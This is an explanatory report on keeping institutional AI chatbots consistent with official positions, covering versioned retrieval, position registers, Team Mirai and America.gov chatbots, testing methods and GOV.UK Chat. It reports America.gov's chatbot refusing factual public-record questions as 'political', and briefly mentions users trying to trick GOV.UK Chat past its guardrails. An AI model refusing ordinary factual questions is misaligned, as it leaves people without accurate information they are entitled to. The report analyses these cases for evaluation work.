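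A later revision of the paper replaced this test with 869 software questions and newer models. With GPT-5.4-mini, VersionRAG scored 94.4% and plain RAG 40.5%. A much simpler program, which had no graph, scored 85.5% by working out which document and version a question concerned and searching only the passages with those labels. VersionRAG's graph mainly helped with questions about changes. For most institutions, a register and a filter of this kind are probably enough to start with.

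The revision also covers laws, which are closer to official positions than software manuals are. The amendments are small edits in long texts. With the same model, VersionRAG scored 74.8% and plain RAG 24.5%, so VersionRAG still got about a quarter of the answers wrong. Language models wrote the questions and the answer key for both new tests, and no legal practitioner reviewed the legal ones.

The researchers also removed intermediate versions from the collection and asked 107 questions about when something had changed. With all versions present, the system named the right version 82% of the time. With about a quarter of them left, it did so 20% of the time, although it still picked the right gap between the remaining versions in 85% of cases. Similarly, an association that had thrown away most of its old statements could tell a caller that its support ended some time between March and September,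 but not when.

### What these tests leave out

People ask about an association's position now or in April, not about version 2 of it. VersionRAG works with version labels and cannot convert a calendar date into a version, and its legal test does not cover the dates on which laws came into force. If the association loaded both of its statements on 25 May, VersionRAG would record which came second, but it would not delay using the second one until 1 June.

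The tests also assume that the versions of a document follow each other in a single line. Software and institutions often have several lines in use at once. A ferry company may change its rules for one route but not another, so "the previous rule" depends on the route. The researchers list this as a limitation and warn against treating their results as evidence about such cases.

An older manual is still correct for anyone who runs the older software, but a superseded position is no longer correct for anyone. Someone who asks about it either wants to know about the past or doesn't know that the position has changed.

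### From the vote to the answer

A correct register entry doesn't change what callers hear until it has reached every part of the system. The association should follow the steps below in order. The right-hand column shows what a caller might hear on 2 June if staff finished every step except that one.

| Step | What staff do | What a caller may hear if it lags |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve | The board votes and approves the exact wording | "The association opposes the bill." |
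| 2. Mark the old text superseded | The owner updates the register and every page that repeats the old position | "Yes, we support the bill." |
| 3. Reindex | The software processes the new and changed texts | "Yes", with a link to a page that now gives the opposite answer |
| 4. Clear caches | The operator deletes stored answers | "Yes" to the usual question, but "No" if the caller rephrases it |
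| 5. Update prompts | An editor removes the old position from every system prompt | "No", but a question about recycling gets "We are proud to back the Bottle Deposit Bill." |
| 6. Rerun tests | Staff ask the three questions about the bill, and others like them | "No, we did not support it in April." |
| 7. Release | The operator switches every channel to the new version | "No" on the website and "Yes" on the telephone |

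Reindexing comes after marking because the index copies the documents' current marks. Clearing the caches comes before testing because a test might otherwise return a stored answer instead of one based on the new texts.

Until 1 June, callers should still hear that the association supports the bill, so staff have to do steps 2 to 6 on a second copy of the system that the public cannot reach. The second copy needs its own cache because the public one will keep storing "yes" until the release. Public web pages also have to change at the moment of release, or a visitor may notice the word "superseded" on 27 May.

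The second step is the easiest to leave half done, because the old position may survive in a brochure that promises to "back every deposit scheme before parliament" without naming the bill. Xu's system helps by linking passages that depend on each other. When one passage changes, the software follows the links, lowers its confidence in the dependent passages and flags them for review, but it can't flag a brochure that it never linked to the bill.

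The old position can also persist in conversations already under way. A caller who began chatting at 11.50 p.m. on 31 May has the old answer in the conversation, and models are less likely to adopt a document's answer once they have given a different one. The simplest remedy is to end open conversations when the new position is released, or to search again before every reply and tell the model that the position has just changed.

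If a newspaper reports the vote early, on 27 May, the association can switch the representative to a holding statement, as a press office would: "The association will make a statement about the bill on 1 June." The same statement is useful if something goes wrong on the day of release. Engineers usually restore the previous version after a bad release, but here that would make the representative tell callers again that the association supports the bill.

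### Team Mirai's manifesto

Team Mirai, a Japanese party founded by the software engineer Takahiro Anno in 2025, drafts its positions in public. Anno had already done this when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 and posted his manifesto on GitHub, a website where programmers store and revise code. GitHub uses version control, which records every change to a text with its date, its author and the words it replaced. Anyone could propose a change to the manifesto. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that a proposal to pay for a vaccine for pregnant women became part of Anno's platform after one day.

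Most voters don't use GitHub, so the team built Idobata, a chatbot that discusses a policy with a voter and files the proposed change. The party had more than 1,700 suggestions by 30 May 2025, according to the engineer Nishio's project log, *Policy Pullic Utilization Project* (2025). Version 1.0 of the manifesto eventually drew about 9,700, 98% of them through Idobata. The party accepted 348, with Anno making the decisions.

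Team Mirai's *政策マニフェスト テーマ別解説版 デジタル民主主義編*, the part of its manifesto on digital democracy, directs readers to a website where they can ask an AI about the policies or suggest changes in the chat. A separate question-and-answer system, "AI Anno", gave 24,309 responses in 2025, according to *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data*.

Schneier on Security's *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* reports that the party used a similar app before the February 2026 election and advertised it as a "manifesto that speaks for itself". By the time The Star published *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026), the chatbot had received nearly 39,000 questions and almost 6,200 suggestions. The party reviewed dozens of suggestions about the sales tax but decided to keep the tax at its existing level, while the major parties promised cuts. The party won 11 seats in the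 election.

These accounts explain how a voter's suggestion reached the manifesto, but not how an accepted change reached the chatbot that answered questions. If the chatbot read the manifesto from GitHub each time someone asked a question, it would have had the new text within moments. If it used a separate index, that index needed rebuilding after each accepted change. The platform could change within a day, so a weekly rebuild would have left the chatbot describing old policies for up to a week.

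Version control provides part of a position register without extra work, because it stores the wording, the date of each change and the text replaced. Everyone can also see a change as soon as the party accepts it, so there is no gap between decision and announcement. But the date of an edit doesn't show when a position takes effect or expires, and the record of changes contains thousands of suggestions that never became policy. A chatbot should search only the accepted text, because the full record contains about 27 rejected or unanswered suggestions for each accepted one, and many of those that weren't accepted are written in the style of a manifesto.

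Positions are also harder to keep current when they exist in several copies. Anno's 2024 manifesto existed as a full set of slides, a summary, a single page and the GitHub text, all of which Nishio lists in *anno2024*. The party's document on digital democracy has "v1.1" in its file name and "v0.1" on its pages, and it links to a summary labelled v0.2. The text may well be up to date despite the labels, but software such as VersionRAG, which takes the version from a document's first pages, would probably file it as 0.1.

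On 26 July 2025, after that summer's election, the party's GitHub collection became a read-only archive, so anyone can still read the old manifesto to see what the party promised in 2025. But a program that copies a paragraph from it gets a promise with no end date, unless the program also records that the collection is archived.

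## What should the representative say when the institution disagrees with itself?

A position register works only if the institution has settled on one position for each question. But a president may dispute what a federal agency has published, and a chatbot that speaks for the whole government still has to answer questions about the subject.

### America.gov's first two days

President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's National Design Studio built the site and the General Services Administration runs it. Its chatbot uses Gemini and Grok to answer questions from about 29,000 government websites, and links to the pages behind each answer. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) quoted the site's boast on launch day that it turned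 "29,000 websites into one".

Associated Press reporters tried it at once. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, lists some of the answers:

- Official federal sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome of the 2020 election.
- The 22nd Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and Trump had already won twice.
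- Recent warming came largely from human emissions, according to federal climate-science pages. (Trump has called climate change a "hoax".)
- The Pentagon was the headquarters of the Department of Defense. (Trump had signed an order the year before promoting the name "Department of War".)

The chatbot began refusing questions while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When the reporters asked again about the 2020 election, it replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when they asked whether Congress had impeached Trump and whether a court had convicted him of felonies, although both are matters of public record.

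The White House responded that day to a question from CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale, according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). In a statement to Axios, it promised to keep updating the site to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". The statement neither confirmed nor denied that anyone had changed the chatbot's instructions.

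On Wednesday, the chatbot gave the mixed replies that Lotz collected before it went back to its launch-day answers. It told the news agency AFP that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections", but it still cited the consumer price index to reject Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, The Straits Times reported.

### Why the answers may have changed

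A change of instructions would best explain Tuesday, because the same reporters got an answer and then a refusal at a single event. It explains Wednesday less well, unless the change reached only part of the system or someone later reversed it.

The service's two models might treat political questions differently. That would explain two users getting different replies at the same moment, but not a switch partway through Tuesday, unless the service had also changed how it divided questions between the models.

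The site's two-hour cache could make it repeat an old answer after a change, but could not cause the change. If the two-hour limit held, the answer Lotz's colleague in Arkansas got on Wednesday morning cannot have been left over from the launch.

Chance could easily produce Wednesday's mixture, but it is a weaker explanation for Tuesday. If the chatbot had refused half of all political questions at random from the start, the probability of its answering the first ten would be 0.5 to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand.

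The answer about inflation is weak evidence of a filter rather than an instruction. A filter on elections and other obviously political subjects might have let the answer through, while an instruction never to contradict the president should have blocked it. But somebody writing an instruction in a hurry could also have forgotten inflation.

Outsiders could not tell which of these causes applied, or whether several did. The GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's request for information about the guardrails, and the chatbot refused to share its instructions. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that probability might explain the changes, but that the guardrails could also be aligning answers with "what the president or his party wants".

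The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas had found the first day's answers generally evidence-based, even where they contradicted the administration. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, posted one of them with the comment "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". His joke treats the chatbot's words as the administration's, and by that standard the refusals were the administration's too. Even if the refusals were accidental, the government let people believe it was hiding the result of an election. It could have let the public check that suspicion by publishing the instructions from before and after the change.

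### Is it the Department of Defense or the Department of War?

The Associated Press listed the answer about the Pentagon among those that went against Trump. The answer did go against the name he prefers, but showing that it contradicted his order is much harder.

*Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), the order published in the Federal Register, opens with Trump's determination that the department "should once again be known as the Department of War". But its working provisions only make the new name an "additional secondary title", which officials may use in correspondence, public communications, ceremonies and non-statutory documents within the executive branch. Other agencies must "recognize and accommodate" the title as long as it causes no confusion about legal obligations. The name "Department of Defense" remains controlling wherever it appears in a statute, until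 the law changes.

The order did not change the law, because a president cannot amend a statute by order. The relevant section of the US Code, on the government site govinfo, reads, "The Department of Defense is an executive department of the United States."

Congress has since considered changing it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put the new name in its version of the annual defense policy bill (Stassis (2026), *Senate committee backs Department of War name change*). Democrats blocked the bill in the Senate on 14 July (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). Eight days later the House passed its own version, which included the new name, by 216 votes to 212 (Freking (2026), *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*). A draft spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), dated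 15 November, still gives money to the "Department of Defense", which strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the renaming was not yet law.

"Department of Defense" was therefore the official name when the chatbot used it, and the executive branch could also use "Department of War" as an official title. The chatbot's answer was incomplete but not a contradiction. A fuller answer would have been "The Pentagon is the headquarters of the Department of Defense, which the executive branch may also call the Department of War." If the chatbot had told users that no Department of War existed, it would arguably have violated the order's requirement to accommodate the title.

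If Congress does change the name, the launch-day answer will be superseded on the day the law takes effect. A register could handle that by adding a new entry with a start date.

### Grounding cannot choose between the leader and the record

The Pentagon question has an answer because the order specifies which name prevails. Without that provision, searching official documents would not have helped much. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025) calls the new name a "secondary title". The Department of Defense's *Trump Renames DOD to Department of War* uses "renames" in its headline and "secondary title" in its first sentence. If software split that page after the headline, a model could correctly report from one passage that Trump had renamed the department and from the other that he had given it a second title. Both answers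 would pass a faithfulness check.

The 2020 election is a harder case because the president's claim also came from inside the government. Leaving his speeches out of the knowledge base favours the record, while adding them gives the model two conflicting official accounts and no basis for choosing between them. In both cases, a person has made the choice by selecting the documents or writing a rule.

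Grounding also favours whoever can edit the documents. The chatbot attributed its answer on warming to "federal climate-science pages". If an administration rewrote those pages, a well-grounded chatbot would report the new text just as faithfully, even though the facts about warming would be the same. Linking each answer to its source shows readers which page it came from, but not what the page used to contain.

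### Four rules for choosing

An operator could tell the representative to rank sources by legal authority, prefer the latest statement, report the disagreement, or decline to answer. The table applies each rule to two questions from America.gov and one from Calder Bay, where the board set the bicycle charge and the chief executive said it would "probably be gone by summer".

| Rule | What is the department at the Pentagon called? | Who won in 2020? | Will the bicycle charge end by summer? |
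|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The Department of Defense | Joe Biden | The board has set no end date |
| Latest statement | The Department of War, if the president spoke last | Donald Trump, if the president spoke last | Probably |
| Report the disagreement | Defense by law, with War as a permitted second title | Biden by the official count, which Trump disputes | The board has set no end date, but the chief executive expects the charge to go |
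| Abstain | Please see the department's website | I don't answer political questions | Please ask our staff |

Ranking by legal authority lets an institution settle the ranking before anyone knows which answers will be embarrassing. It also fits the definition of an official position. The order on the department's name follows this rule, as does the Food and Drug Administration for its advisory opinions.

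Authority can settle rules but not facts. Who won in 2020 has a legal answer, because US law makes the winner depend on electoral votes, which Congress counts. The law doesn't settle whether fraud was widespread or what causes global warming. A president's order can change what agencies call a department, but an order declaring that he had won in 2020 couldn't change how many votes he got. A representative that automatically ranked the new order above the old count would give a false answer.

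The rule of preferring the latest statement is easy to automate and often right. When one board changes its own fare, the later decision replaces the earlier one. A democratic argument also supports the rule. Voters elect new leaders partly to change what the government does, and a chatbot that kept following the previous administration's documents would obstruct that change.

But under this rule, a remark overrides any earlier decision. Riders would hear that the bicycle charge was probably ending, though the board had never discussed it. Two rival officials could also change the government's answer repeatedly by speaking in turn. The rule is safe when the statements come from the same authority on the same subject, which is how the register uses it. It is useless for past events such as elections, because later statements don't change the result.

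Reporting the disagreement is the most informative of the four options. A user who reads that Biden won the official count and that the president disputes the result gets accurate information and can see who holds which view. The chatbot also doesn't have to judge the president who launched it.

Reporting both positions can mislead. "Federal records show one result and the president maintains another" is accurate, but a reader could conclude that the question is open, so the reply has to include the basis for each claim. A company can also fairly object that it needn't tell customers about every argument between its managers, and someone buying a ferry ticket wants one price. This kind of answer is also harder for models to produce, as Peters and colleagues saw when they added a conflicting passage.

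Abstention suits a service that exists to help people with passports and benefits. It prevents the chatbot from inventing a position, and British press officers do something similar when they send party-political questions to the party. If America.gov had announced at launch that it would not discuss elections, and kept to it, few people would have accused it of hiding anything.

The weakness is in deciding what counts as political. If a fact counts as political whenever a leader disputes it, a leader can remove any fact from the service by disputing it. Refusing to answer can also mislead readers. If a chatbot on a government website declines to name the winner of an election held six years earlier, a reader may think the result is in doubt, even though the chatbot has said nothing false.

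None of the four approaches works alone. On matters the institution decides, such as fares, names and eligibility, the representative should follow the decision with the highest legal authority, or the latest one if several have equal rank. On facts the institution doesn't control, it should give the finding of the body responsible for the record, name that body, and mention the leader's disagreement when relevant to the question. It should abstain only when nobody has adopted a position and no record exists, or when the institution has publicly ruled out the subject for everyone.

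### One voice against accurate information

An elected president can make a serious case that a government chatbot should follow the president's position. Voters can remove a president, but they don't elect the people who maintain agency web pages or write system prompts. If the chatbot publicly contradicts the president, those people have in effect decided the government's position. This problem would arise under administrations of every party, and the staff would not always be right.

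This argument is persuasive for policy. If a president opposes a treaty, the government's chatbot should report that the government opposes it, whatever the diplomats think. The argument is much weaker for facts. An election gives the winner the power to govern, not to revise the price index. Voters also need accurate figures to judge whether the president has governed well, so requiring the government to speak with one voice about those figures would undermine the elections that give the president authority.

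Governments have less excuse than companies here. A customer who distrusts an airline's chatbot can usually book with another airline, but only the US government issues US passports. Courts also rarely make the US government honour its mistaken advice, so the citizen often bears the consequences.

That harm may soon grow. America.gov plans to let people apply for and track services such as Medicare and passports from 2027. The order Trump signed at the launch covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, with some exceptions, and gives the White House budget office until late December 2026 to tell agencies how to connect (Stan). Suppose a president then announces on television that a benefit now starts at age 60, while the legal age is still 65. A chatbot that followed the president would tell a 61-year-old woman that she qualified, and she might cancel her private insurance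 before the agency rejected her application.

### How far loyalty should go

A representative can be loyal to its institution in many ways without deceiving anyone. The Help Desk can defend the bicycle charge with the board's reasons, leave out how each member voted, and decline to speculate about next year. British press officers work under a similar rule against misleading people.

The limit matters for Calder Bay's mistaken official view that the charge has not put cyclists off. The Help Desk should not state that view as fact. It should attribute the view to the company and add, in the same answer, that the company's own counts and surveys suggest otherwise.

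The model should not have a general licence to correct the institution, because it might change new rules back to the old ones it learned in training. The exception should cover only conflicts between an official position and the institution's own records. The software can flag a possible conflict, but a person should confirm each one by checking whether the counts are sound and whether the position concerns the same thing.

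That person should probably not work for the press office, which has an interest in defending the line it wrote. For inflation, the natural choice is the statistical agency that compiles the index. While the agency and the leader's office disagree, the representative can keep giving the published figure with its source and date.

Some leaders won't accept this, because it means paying for a system that may embarrass them. They can still stop the chatbot from discussing a subject, provided they announce the exclusion, apply it to every user and link to the public record. A voter who asks who won the 2020 election would then get a link to the official count instead of an answer from the chatbot.

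## How can an institution find contradictions before the public does?

An institution can test its AI representative with questions before release, compare the answers with its official positions, and keep checking real answers afterwards. The tests need to include subjects the AI is supposed to avoid. If a government tells its chatbot not to discuss elections, somebody still has to ask it about elections to find out whether it complies.

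GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and Anthropic's Claude models to answer questions from the guidance on the British government's website. Its developers test each change against questions with known answers, have experts read conversations, and monitor live answers automatically, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

### Building the test set

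A test set is a list of questions, each paired with answers the institution would accept. For GOV.UK Chat, staff pair users' questions with an "ideal answer", according to a record that DSIT, Britain's technology department, published in October 2025. Their testing tool, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, runs each question through one part of the system and compares the output with the expected one.

Calder Bay could write its test set from its position register. For lost property, which it has kept for 60 days instead of 30 since 1 June, the questions for 10 July might include these:

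| Kind of question | Example | Acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | How long do you keep lost property? | 60 days |
| Paraphrase | I left my umbrella on the 8.15 five weeks ago. Is it too late? | No, Calder Bay keeps items for 60 days |
| Leading | Since you clear everything out after 30 days, should I stop looking? | No, the period is now 60 days |
| About the past | How long did you keep lost property in April? | 30 days |
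| No official answer | Will you post my bag to Canada? | Calder Bay has no rule on this, so please ask our staff |
| Pushback | A deckhand told me it was 30 days, and she works there. | The period is still 60 days |

The umbrella question works because five weeks is longer than the old period and shorter than the new one. "I left my umbrella yesterday" would get the same answer under both rules, so it couldn't show which one the AI was using.

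Paraphrases should include changes as trivial as writing "nyc" for "NYC", which affected New York's chatbot. A language model can write dozens of variants, but a person should check that they all still have the same answer. Leading questions are fair tests because a rider who has read the old leaflet will ask one in good faith.

When Calder Bay has no position, the Help Desk passes the test by declining to answer. The test also has to count unnecessary refusals, because a Help Desk that refused every question would never contradict anything. GOV.UK Chat now answers 88% of the questions within its scope, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In an earlier pilot, some users got no answer because of how they had phrased the question, so the developers had the chatbot ask them what they meant.

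To test long conversations, an institution needs a tester who keeps pushing. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) automated this by having a language model play a bank customer, with fixed rules for what the customer does at important moments. For example, if the AI system freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer reveals that one of them has turned up in a jacket pocket. Calder Bay could write a rule such as "if the Help Desk answers 60 days, insist that a deckhand said 30, then ask again three questions later". Staff should check every answer in the conversation, because the Help Desk might accept the wrong figure partway through and return to the right one by the end.

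The people who build a system tend to ask it questions they expect it to handle. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes how colleagues from across government tried as hard as they could to break GOV.UK Chat in its early trials. According to *Support GOV.UK Chat*, departments can also test it through a separate web interface, so the people who know a rule best can ask about it.

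### Rerunning the tests after every change

When a position changes, the answer key has to change too, or the test will mark correct answers as wrong, as happened to Hu and colleagues. If Calder Bay's testing software reads the expected answers from the position register, the key will update whenever the register does.

The rerun should also cover related positions. After the lost-property change, the Help Desk might still tell riders that unclaimed items go to charity after a month. It might also start telling them that Calder Bay keeps passports for 60 days, although the rule on passports never changed. Staff can find most of these errors by rerunning every question whose register entry shares a subject or source document with the changed position's entry, plus a random selection of the rest.

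A new model, an edited system prompt or a rebuilt index can also change answers. If two of these change at once, nobody will know which one caused a new mistake. According to *govuk-chat*, GOV.UK Chat's developers can test against a frozen copy of the search index, so they can compare two models on the same documents. Calder Bay would also need a final test on the live index, because testing on a frozen copy can't show whether the new rule reached the live one.

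Someone can make a failed test pass quickly by adding "the lost-property period is 60 days" to the system prompt, but the old leaflet stays in the index and causes a wrong answer to another question. The Government Digital Service rules out fixes aimed at single queries because its chatbot covers hundreds of thousands of pages. Calder Bay could discourage such fixes by hiding part of the test set from whoever makes the repairs.

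### What a clean result proves

Suppose the Help Desk answers 300 test questions without a contradiction. If its true rate of contradictions is *p*, the chance of such a result in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

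The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 100 wrong answers in 10,000. To lower that limit to 0.1%, Calder Bay would need 3,000 clean tests.

The rule also applies when a system in public use shows no failures. The Government Digital Service reported that users made 508 attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat into an inappropriate or harmful reply during its two public pilots, and that its guardrails stopped them all. If these were independent tests, up to 0.6% of such attempts could still succeed. That limit holds only if future attackers use the same methods.

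It is hard to make the tests independent. If the Help Desk has the wrong text for a position, it will probably fail every paraphrase of the question, so asking 10 questions in 30 versions each is much closer to running 10 tests than 300. The result also applies only to the mix of questions tested, so Calder Bay should use a random sample of riders' real questions to estimate the failure rate and a separate set of awkward questions to find faults.

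A test that finds no contradictions overall can still miss a high contradiction rate on one subject. If only 12 of the 300 questions concern lost property, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 22% for the contradiction rate on that subject.

### Asking the same question many times

A model may answer a question correctly today and wrongly tomorrow, so testing each question once isn't enough. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that a system succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. In the test, a language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop, and the AI system has to help while following the company's rules on matters such as refunds. Software then checks whether the company's database ended up in the right state.

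*Bank-World* (2026) gives the formula for estimating pass^k from eight attempts at each task. For *n* attempts at each of *N* tasks, with *c* successes on task *i*, it is

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass^k is the share of groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded. Suppose the Help Desk gets a question right 6 times out of 8. Eight attempts make 28 pairs, and both answers are right in 15 of them, so pass^2 is 54%. Pass^8 is zero because not all eight answers were right. Developers often publish a different measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can try several times and keep the best result, but a rider gets only one answer.

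When Yao and colleagues published *τ-bench*, the best systems completed fewer than half the tasks, and pass^8 was below 25% in the shop. *τ-Knowledge* is a harder successor, in which the AI system must find a bank's rules among 698 documents. At its release in March 2026, the best system passed 25.5% of the tasks on one attempt, and none passed more than 13.4% on all four. More recent results are higher:

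| Test | Model | One attempt | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *τ-Knowledge* | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 attempts) |
| Thinkingbox (business workflows) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 attempts) |
| Thinkingbox (business workflows) | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% (20 attempts) |
| FinancialAuditBench (audit tasks) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% (8 attempts) |
| FinancialAuditBench (audit tasks) | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% (8 attempts) |

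The GPT-5.5 scores come from *τ-knowledge*, an update by Sierra, which develops the test. The other scores come from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) and *FinancialAuditBench* (2026). Qwen3.8 Max has since reached 51.3% on the single-attempt measure for the banking tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

These tasks are much harder than quoting a fare. The banking ones require information from 18.6 documents on average, and some take 33 actions, so the scores don't indicate how often the Help Desk would misstate a position. The pattern of failures is more useful. If every audit task were equally hard and each attempt independent, a model that passed 69% of attempts would pass all eight attempts on only 5% of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all eight on 44%, so its failures must cluster on particular tasks. Claude Opus 5's failures also clustered on the business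 workflows, where it passed 241 tasks on all 20 attempts, failed 106 on all 20, and had mixed results on about 160.

The Help Desk will probably get some questions wrong every time and others only some of the time. A single run exposes the first kind. If the Help Desk gets a question wrong one time in ten, a single run will usually miss the fault, but ten runs will catch it 65% of the time and twenty runs 88%. Calder Bay should therefore repeat the questions where a mistake would be serious, though the repeats don't count as extra independent tests under the 3/n rule. A newer model may not remove the need for this, since Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily.

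### Checking real answers automatically

The public will ask questions that no tester thought of. Mark Sewards read every transcript to find such questions, but GOV.UK Chat received more than 15,000 questions in its first seven weeks in the government's app. At that volume, staff need software to select which answers they read.

Some checkers use textual entailment, which means testing whether one text, if true, makes another true. A small model trained on pairs of sentences estimates whether the official text supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, a language model first splits the answer into single claims, and software finds the closest passage of evidence for each. The answer's score is then

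$$s=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}P(\text{evidence } e_j \text{ entails claim } c_j)$$

A score of 0 means full support and 1 means none. The average can hide a serious error. If an answer makes ten claims, nine fully supported and one giving the old 30-day period, it scores 0.1. Calder Bay should look at the worst claim instead. It should also use the register entry in force as the evidence, not whatever passage the search returned. Entailment models need little compute, but *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) recounts that ones trained on standard sentence pairs did poorly when researchers first used them to check summaries.

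An institution can also give a second language model the official position and the answer, and ask whether both can be true. This method handles indirect wording better, and its results agree well with people's judgments, but it adds a cost to every question and may let plausible inferences through. GOV.UK Chat uses a language model to run a second check on each answer before the user sees it. In the 2025 version, according to DSIT, this check looked for unwanted advice and for problems of language, tone and quality. It might well miss a politely worded answer that states the wrong rule.

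An institution can use formal rules, rather than a language model's judgment, to decide whether an answer contradicts its position. Staff write each position as a condition, such as "if the item is a passport, it goes to the police after 7 days; otherwise the period is 60 days". A language model extracts the item and the stated period from the answer, and an ordinary program compares them with the rule. The program gives the same verdict every time, but the language model can extract the wrong details. The method suits fares, deadlines and eligibility, but not a promise to make cycling "easy and affordable", which nobody can write as a condition.

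Software can also ask the same question several times and flag any differences between the answers. This needs no record of the official position, but it takes several times as much computing and misses any error that appears in every answer. If the search always returns the old leaflet, the Help Desk will consistently answer "30 days."

Institutions should test a checker on their own answers before relying on it. This is difficult because, as *FaithLens* (2025) points out, people labelling the same answers often disagree about which claims the evidence supports.

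### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the Help Desk gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 contradict an official position. A checker catches 90% of the contradictions and wrongly flags 5% of the good answers. It finds 90 contradictions, misses 10 and raises 495 false alarms (5% of 9,900). The share of its flags that are real is

$$\frac{90}{90+495}\approx 15\%$$

The checker is fairly good, but contradictions are so rare that even a small error rate on the good answers swamps them.

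For the same reason, a vendor's accuracy figure can mean very little. This checker classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 answers correctly, so its vendor could advertise 95% accuracy, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. On a test set where half the answers were contradictions, 95% of the checker's flags would be real. A buyer should ask for the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, then calculate what share of flags would be real given how common contradictions are in its own answers.

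Improving the catch rate from 90% to 99% would raise the share of flags that are real only slightly, to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%.

Even though only about 15% of the answers it flags are wrong, the checker saves staff a lot of work. At two minutes each, they could review the 585 flagged answers in about 20 hours, while reading all 10,000 would take 333. Letting the checker block every flagged answer would be harder to justify, because it would keep correct answers from 495 riders.

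Flags about a recently changed position deserve attention first. If 25 of the 50 answers about lost property in June are wrong, the same checker would flag about 22 of them and only one of the correct answers. Missed errors are harder to study because only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged answers are wrong, so a small sample will probably contain none. Calder Bay can estimate the share of errors the checker catches by mixing in answers that staff have deliberately made wrong.

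### What outsiders found in GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat's developers increased the number of users in stages, which limited how many people a fault could mislead. They began with internal trials, then let in a dozen users, then invited 1,000. Two later pilots had 10,136 users on the web and 641 in the app. The developers added the chatbot to the app for everyone on 26 March 2026 without announcing it, and officially launched it on 14 May, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

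Accuracy rose from 76% to 90% across all topics, by the developers' own measure. Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance. Many of the other 10% answer only part of the question, so not all of them are contradictions.

Outsiders still found serious mistakes. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tried the chatbot on common tax questions. It handled one about bank interest well. But it said no capital gains tax would arise if someone gave a house to their sister, although the tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value. It also told someone with a £33,000 pension that they would not have to repay their winter fuel payment, although repayment depends on total taxable income. LITRG's tests were limited, but they indicated that the chatbot was less than 90% reliable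 on tax. According to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*, the tax expert Dan Neidle also called some of the answers misleading, which the government disputed.

An average of 90% across all topics can include a much lower figure for tax, which was among the subjects people asked about most after the quiet launch. A separate target for each major subject would show such a gap before launch. Outside test sets may help too. The ODI, a British data institute, has released one called CitizenQuery-UK and plans to refresh it regularly.

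Institutions can't count on users to report mistakes. In early tests, some people believed GOV.UK Chat could not be wrong because its information came from GOV.UK, and some believed they would notice any error, according to the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024).

### After an error

Suppose that on 12 July a checker flags a "30 days" answer about lost property, and a staff member confirms the mistake. Calder Bay now needs to know who else received it. Its log must therefore record the time, question and answer, along with the version of the position, the passages, the system prompt and the model that produced the answer. Staff can then list every answer since 1 June that drew on the old leaflet.

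GOV.UK Chat stores questions, answers and details of the model's responses for 12 months, and links each answer to the passages it was based on. Its index changes whenever someone publishes or updates a page, so a log should keep the text the model received, not only a link.

A correction should give the wrong answer, the right one and what the person can still do: "On 10 July we told you that we keep lost property for 30 days. The correct period is 60 days, so your bag may still be here." According to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, users sign in and the service keeps their conversation history. A correction could appear in that history. Riders use the Help Desk anonymously, so Calder Bay could invite them to leave an email address for corrections. It could also post a notice on the Help Desk's page for everyone else.

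DSIT's record provides for no appeals or review, because the tool makes no decisions. That is a narrow view of the harm, since someone who hears that a gift is tax-free may give their house away. Britain's rules for government services, set out in *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in services*, do require a chatbot's operator to tell users how to reach a human, which helps people who already suspect that something is wrong.

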